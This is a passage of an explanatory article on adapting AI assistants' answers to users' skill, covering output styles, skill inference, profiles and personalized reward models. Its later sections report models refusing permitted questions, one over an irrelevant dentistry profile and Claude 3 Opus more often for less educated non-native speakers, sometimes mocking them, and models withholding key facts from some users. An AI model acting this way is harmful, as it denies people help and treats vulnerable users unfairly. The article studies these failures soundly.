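A setting applies the same choice to every answer. OpenAI gives developers who build on its GPT-5 models a `verbosity` setting, which can be low, medium (the default) or high. It influences how detailed answers are but sets no firm limit. Developers can also cap the number of tokens, but they can't set a minimum. The `verbosity` setting doesn't specify what the extra detail should be, so on "high" a beginner could get more background or more special cases.

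Claude Code's settings are more specific. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, it has four built-in styles besides its default, and three of them change how much the model explains:

- *Concise* puts the result in the first sentence and answers simple questions in one to three sentences.
- *Explanatory* does the task as usual and adds short "Insight" blocks, each with two or three points about the code.
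- *Learning* adds the same blocks and also leaves a few lines for the user to write wherever the code involves a real design decision. The model then waits, and comments on what the user wrote.

Concise is fairly new. In September 2025, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Output styles* listed only Explanatory and Learning as additions to the default.

The Insight blocks appear in the conversation, not in the files, so a beginner can get an explanation without adding comments that colleagues have to maintain. Concise keeps some things at full length, including security warnings, failing test output and any explanation the user asks for. Whether Learning suits someone depends more on their goal than on their skill. A beginner with an assignment due at midnight may not want to write part of the code.

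Style settings help only people who find them and enter them correctly. Claude Code users can pick a style from a menu or with a command, but those who type `explanatory` instead of `Explanatory` in a settings file get the default style. There seems to be no published evidence on whether beginners use these controls. Anthropic wrote Claude Code's default instructions for software engineering, so a beginner who never changes the style gets an assistant set up for professional work.

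People may also choose the wrong setting. After the quiz, some of Shen and Tamkin's participants wished they had asked for deeper explanations, but they might well have picked Concise while they were working.

### Asking a question first

An assistant can also ask, "Do you just need the fix, or do you want to know why this happens?" This works better than asking whether someone is a beginner, because a beginner may want only the fix and an expert may want the reason. People also label their own skill inconsistently.

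A clarifying question takes time from everyone, including people the default answer would have suited. Suppose that 65% of users are beginners, that a beginner loses ten minutes when an explanation is missing, and that an experienced programmer loses one minute reading an unneeded one. The average user then loses 21 seconds if everyone gets the long answer and six and a half minutes if everyone gets the short one. If a clarifying question takes 15 seconds to read and answer, it saves only six seconds compared with the long default. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why asking probably makes more sense before an hour of work than before a two-line fix.

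Some users don't want to be asked at all. Claude Code's fourth extra style, *Proactive*, has the model make reasonable assumptions about routine decisions instead of stopping to ask.

### Inferring skill from the question

A model can guess a user's skill from their question instead of asking about it. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tested a system that makes this guess from wording and typing rhythm, and also tested whether people prefer answers written for their level.

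The 40 participants were students of chemistry, computer science or business, with an average age of 23. Each spent 25 minutes on a task in each subject, so they were often working outside their own field. Before sending a question, they rated their knowledge of its topic on a five-level scale from novice to expert. They then saw two answers from GPT-4o side by side, in random order. GPT-4o wrote one as usual and the other after receiving the participant's self-rating and a description of what people at that level need. Participants didn't know which was which.

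Across 1,270 questions, average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the adapted ones. The adapted answers relied on what participants had reported about themselves, not on the system's guesses.

Matching the answer to the reader may not explain the whole gain. The adapted answers came with guidance on good explanation that the ordinary ones lacked, and nobody saw an answer written for the wrong level. The answers may also have differed in length, even though Park and colleagues used the same generation settings for both.

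#### Guessing from words and keystrokes

To guess a person's level, the system calculated 12 numbers for each word they typed. Ten described the timing of the keystrokes, such as how long each key stayed down. The other two were typing speed and the number of times the person pressed backspace. GPT-4.1 then chose one of the five levels using these numbers, the question, and ten earlier questions from the same person with that person's self-ratings.

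Its guesses were off by an average of 0.40 levels, compared with 0.49 using wording alone and 0.79 using typing alone. The best earlier method that Park and colleagues tried had an error of 1.16, but that is easy to beat. Guessing "novice" every time would have given an error of about 0.95, because participants rated themselves as novices for 651 of the 1,270 questions.

Adding keystroke data did correct some misreadings. One participant asked the chatbot to "tell me everything that you know" about two ways of scheduling processes in an operating system. From the wording alone, the model interpreted this as a novice's request for an overview. But the participant had typed the technical terms quickly and steadily, and with that information the model chose "expert," which matched the participant's self-rating.

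#### The follow-up

Sixteen participants came back to rate three new answers to each of 522 questions they had asked. A newer model, GPT-5.3, wrote one answer without information about the participant's skill, one using the participant's self-rated skill, and one using the system's guess of it.

| Self-rated level | Questions | No skill information | Self-rated skill | Inferred skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
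| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

The overall averages were 3.59 without skill information, 4.01 with self-rated skill and 3.98 with inferred skill. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Novices, beginners and experts gained about half a point or more from answers based on their self-ratings, while intermediates gained almost nothing (3.66 to 3.67), perhaps because an ordinary answer may already suit them. The figures for individual levels are uncertain because there were so few people, and the expert figures come from only 25 questions.

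People's ratings of their own expertise bore some relation to their knowledge. On a nine-question quiz after the tasks, those who called themselves novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, depending on the subject, and those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7. Each participant saw both kinds of answer, so the quiz can't show which kind people learned more from. It's also unclear whether the results would hold for people other than university students.

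Collecting keystroke data is a privacy risk, because typing patterns differ enough between people to help identify them. The data can also mislead, since a motor impairment, tiredness or an unfamiliar keyboard can slow someone down, and a second-language speaker may type English terms hesitantly despite knowing the subject well. The study also disabled copying and pasting, but programmers often paste in code and error messages, which have no typing rhythm. Keystrokes reduced the error by only 0.09 levels, so a developer would probably do better to rely on wording and a few self-ratings.

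### Remembering the person

A stored profile saves users from describing their background each time. The model receives facts from earlier conversations, such as "experienced Python programmer," along with the new question.

A general note about a person's skill can mislead because skill depends on the topic. Park and colleagues' participants raised their self-ratings within a session as they learned and lowered them when they met something unfamiliar. Most of Shen and Tamkin's participants were experienced Python programmers, but all of them were new to Trio. A note such as "has never used Trio" would be more useful than "experienced Python programmer," but someone would have to delete it once the person learned Trio.

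Irrelevant facts in a profile can also make a model's answers worse. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put short first-person descriptions before factual questions. In one case, a user described as an orthodontist asked which river flows through a famous gorge, and the model replied that it couldn't answer because its knowledge was focused on dentistry.

Unrelated descriptions affected stronger models less. With an unrelated description, the share of biomedical questions that Claude 3 Sonnet answered correctly fell from 40% to 18%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 53% to 44%, and its accuracy on trivia questions barely changed. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may ignore irrelevant details more reliably. Still, a developer can reduce the risk by giving the model only the parts of a profile that are relevant to the question.

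### Reward models that distinguish between people

The methods so far give a finished model information about the reader. Developers can also build differences between readers into the reward model. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this by adding a short list of numbers, *z*, that represents one person's tastes. The chance that this person prefers answer A to answer B becomes

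σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

where r is the reward and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. With the same two answers, one person's *z* can give the long answer the higher reward and another person's *z* the short one. Nobody tells the system what the numbers mean. It learns them like this:

1. Several choices by one person go into an *encoder*, a network that estimates a range of likely values for *z*.
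2. The system draws a value from that range.
3. The reward model uses that value to predict another choice by the same person.
4. Training adjusts both networks to improve the predictions. A penalty keeps the encoder's ranges close to a standard one, so that it can't simply give each person an arbitrary code.

In symbols, training maximizes the average of

ln σ(r(preferred, z) − r(rejected, z)) − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

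where q is the range that the encoder estimates, p is the standard range, and KL measures how far apart they are. When a new user makes a few choices, the encoder estimates their *z*, and the reward model can score answers for them.

The method works without anyone's age, job or first language, but it requires several choices linked to the same person, which anonymous preference pairs don't provide. Poddar and colleagues compare the burden on a new user to answering two to eight survey questions.

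Whether that is enough depends on how much people differ. In the invented example, beginners prefer the long answer with probability 0.9 and experienced programmers with probability 0.2. If the groups are equally large, someone who picks the long answer twice has a 95% chance of being a beginner. But if the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.65, roughly as for MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts, someone who picks the long answer eight times in a row still has only a 59% chance of being in the first group. The method only needs to learn the person's own taste, though, and those eight choices would still reveal a lot about it.

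In one test, half the simulated users cared about helpfulness and half about honesty. When the two groups preferred different answers, an ordinary reward model built on Llama-2-7B predicted 47% of choices correctly, and the personalized one predicted 76%. With four kinds of user and the older GPT-2, the figures were 53% and 61%. Poddar and colleagues illustrate the method with users who disagree about detail, but they didn't test such users. Their language experiments tested only reward models, and they trained systems to act on *z* only in simulated robot tasks.

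*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the encoder can "collapse," giving people with different preferences nearly the same *z*, so the reward model treats everyone alike again. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) instead guides the reward model with a persona in a prompt. Unlike *z*, the persona is written in words, so the user could read and correct it.

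#### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* trains one model to make the average reward of the worst-off group as high as possible, rather than tailoring answers to each person. Developers need to separate the groups during training, but the finished model doesn't need information about who is asking.

In the invented example, always giving the long answer pleases 90% of beginners and 20% of experienced programmers. Giving the long answer half the time and the short answer the other half pleases 50% of each group, and any other mix pleases less than 50% of one group. But if 65% of users are beginners, switching from always giving the long answer to the even mix lowers the share of all users who are pleased from 65.5% to 50%.

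The result also depends on where developers set zero on the reward scale. That choice is arbitrary because comparisons show only the difference between two answers' rewards. If the short answer counts as zero for everyone, the long one is worth +2.20 to beginners and −1.39 to experienced programmers, so maximizing the worst-off group's reward means always giving the short answer. If the long answer counts as zero for everyone, it means always giving the long one.

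Poddar and colleagues had a related problem, because the rewards they learned for different people were on very different scales. They replaced each reward with the probability that the person would prefer that answer to others, which always lies between 0 and 1. With this measure, the example gives the even mix.

Protecting the worst-off group works best when some answer suits everyone fairly well. In the 2025 *SharedRep-RLHF* experiments, where the groups shared a preference for brevity, the majority benefited too. If a short answer with optional detail pleased 70% of both groups, a system using this method would choose it over any mix of the other two answers.

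### Worse answers for people the model underestimates

Adapting to a reader can do harm when the model assumes that some people can't use, or don't deserve, a good answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with a short description of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native English speakers than when given no description. On science exam questions, Claude was also significantly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's slight drop could have been due to chance.

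Claude refused almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the user was not described. Among the refusals, 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, and some imitated broken English.

The models only had to pick an option, so adjusting an explanation to the user's level can't account for this. However, the user descriptions were often caricatures, and people rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that ChatGPT's memory feature could supply such a description without the user repeating it.

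Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Tests of newer models have found less obvious differences. For *MIRA* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues worded 60 low-risk health questions in several ways, in English and Chinese, and put them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered every question, but when the wording suggested that the user knew little about health, they left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Medically trained reviewers checked a sample of 230 answers and found no factual errors.

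Part of this difference may be reasonable, because someone who asks about "mast cells" and "histamine release" is more clearly asking for a mechanism than someone who asks why they get hives. Leaving out the next steps is harder to justify. Questions in Chinese didn't consistently get worse answers than questions in English, and the effect of language varied by model.

Even within one language, how fluently a person writes a request may affect the quality of the answer. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a model to translate Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then collected answers from 34 open-weight models. Each step down on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points lower on a five-point quality scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Some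 less fluent prompts were also vaguer, so the models may sometimes have had less information. The requests were all writing tasks, and another model rated the answers.

Models can also give less information to people who seem knowledgeable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking on behalf of 12 imaginary users. Five of the models gave self-described experts fewer facts than they gave novices. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers covered an average of 2.7 of seven kinds of fact for experts and 4.2 for novices. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more. The experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so their claim to expertise may not be the only cause.

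None of these studies tested programming help. Because they used different questions and measures, they can't show how much models have improved since 2024. If programming answers follow the same pattern, a second-language speaker who words a question awkwardly might get a fix without an explanation, and an expert might not be told about a side effect.

### Simpler wording or less information

A model asked to simplify an answer by using easier words may also leave things out. In an example from *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025), GPT-4o-mini's ordinary definition of "bat" includes the animal and the piece of sports equipment, while its simplified definition mentions only the animal. The same could happen with the C keyword `static`, which makes a variable keep its value between calls when used inside a function and hides a name from other files when used outside one. A beginner who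 learns only one meaning may misread programs that use the other.

Here are three ways to explain the function that remembers names:

| Explanation | Wording | Gives the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Default arguments are evaluated at definition, so calls share one mutable object. | Technical | Yes |
| Python makes the default list once. Every call that doesn't pass a list uses that same list. | Plain | Yes |
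| Don't use `[]` as a default. Use `None`. | Plain | No |

The last is the shortest and easiest to read, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a dictionary would do. The middle one gives a beginner the cause without the technical terms.

Akpinar and colleagues argue that a model may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the facts the same. That works for questions with a single correct answer. In an explanation, the writer also has to choose which facts to include, and an expert doesn't need all of them. For example, a lung doctor who wants to quit smoking doesn't need to be told that smoking is harmful.

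Yousefi and colleagues propose a *factual floor*, a set of core facts that everyone should get when they are relevant, while tone, wording and level of detail can vary. A short instruction to do this narrowed the differences between users in all six models, but its effect on the total number of facts varied, so developers would have to test it on each model. The floor also can't be identical for everyone. Before the instruction was added, every model mentioned prescription drugs less often to teenagers than to adults, which may be partly right, because US regulators haven't approved those drugs to help teenagers quit smoking.

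The minimum for a coding answer might be the fix, one sentence on what caused the bug, and any side effect that could damage data or break other code. This adds about 20 words to the two-line fix for the default list. If the minimum included everything a beginner might want to know, experienced programmers would again have to skip four numbered steps to reach the code.
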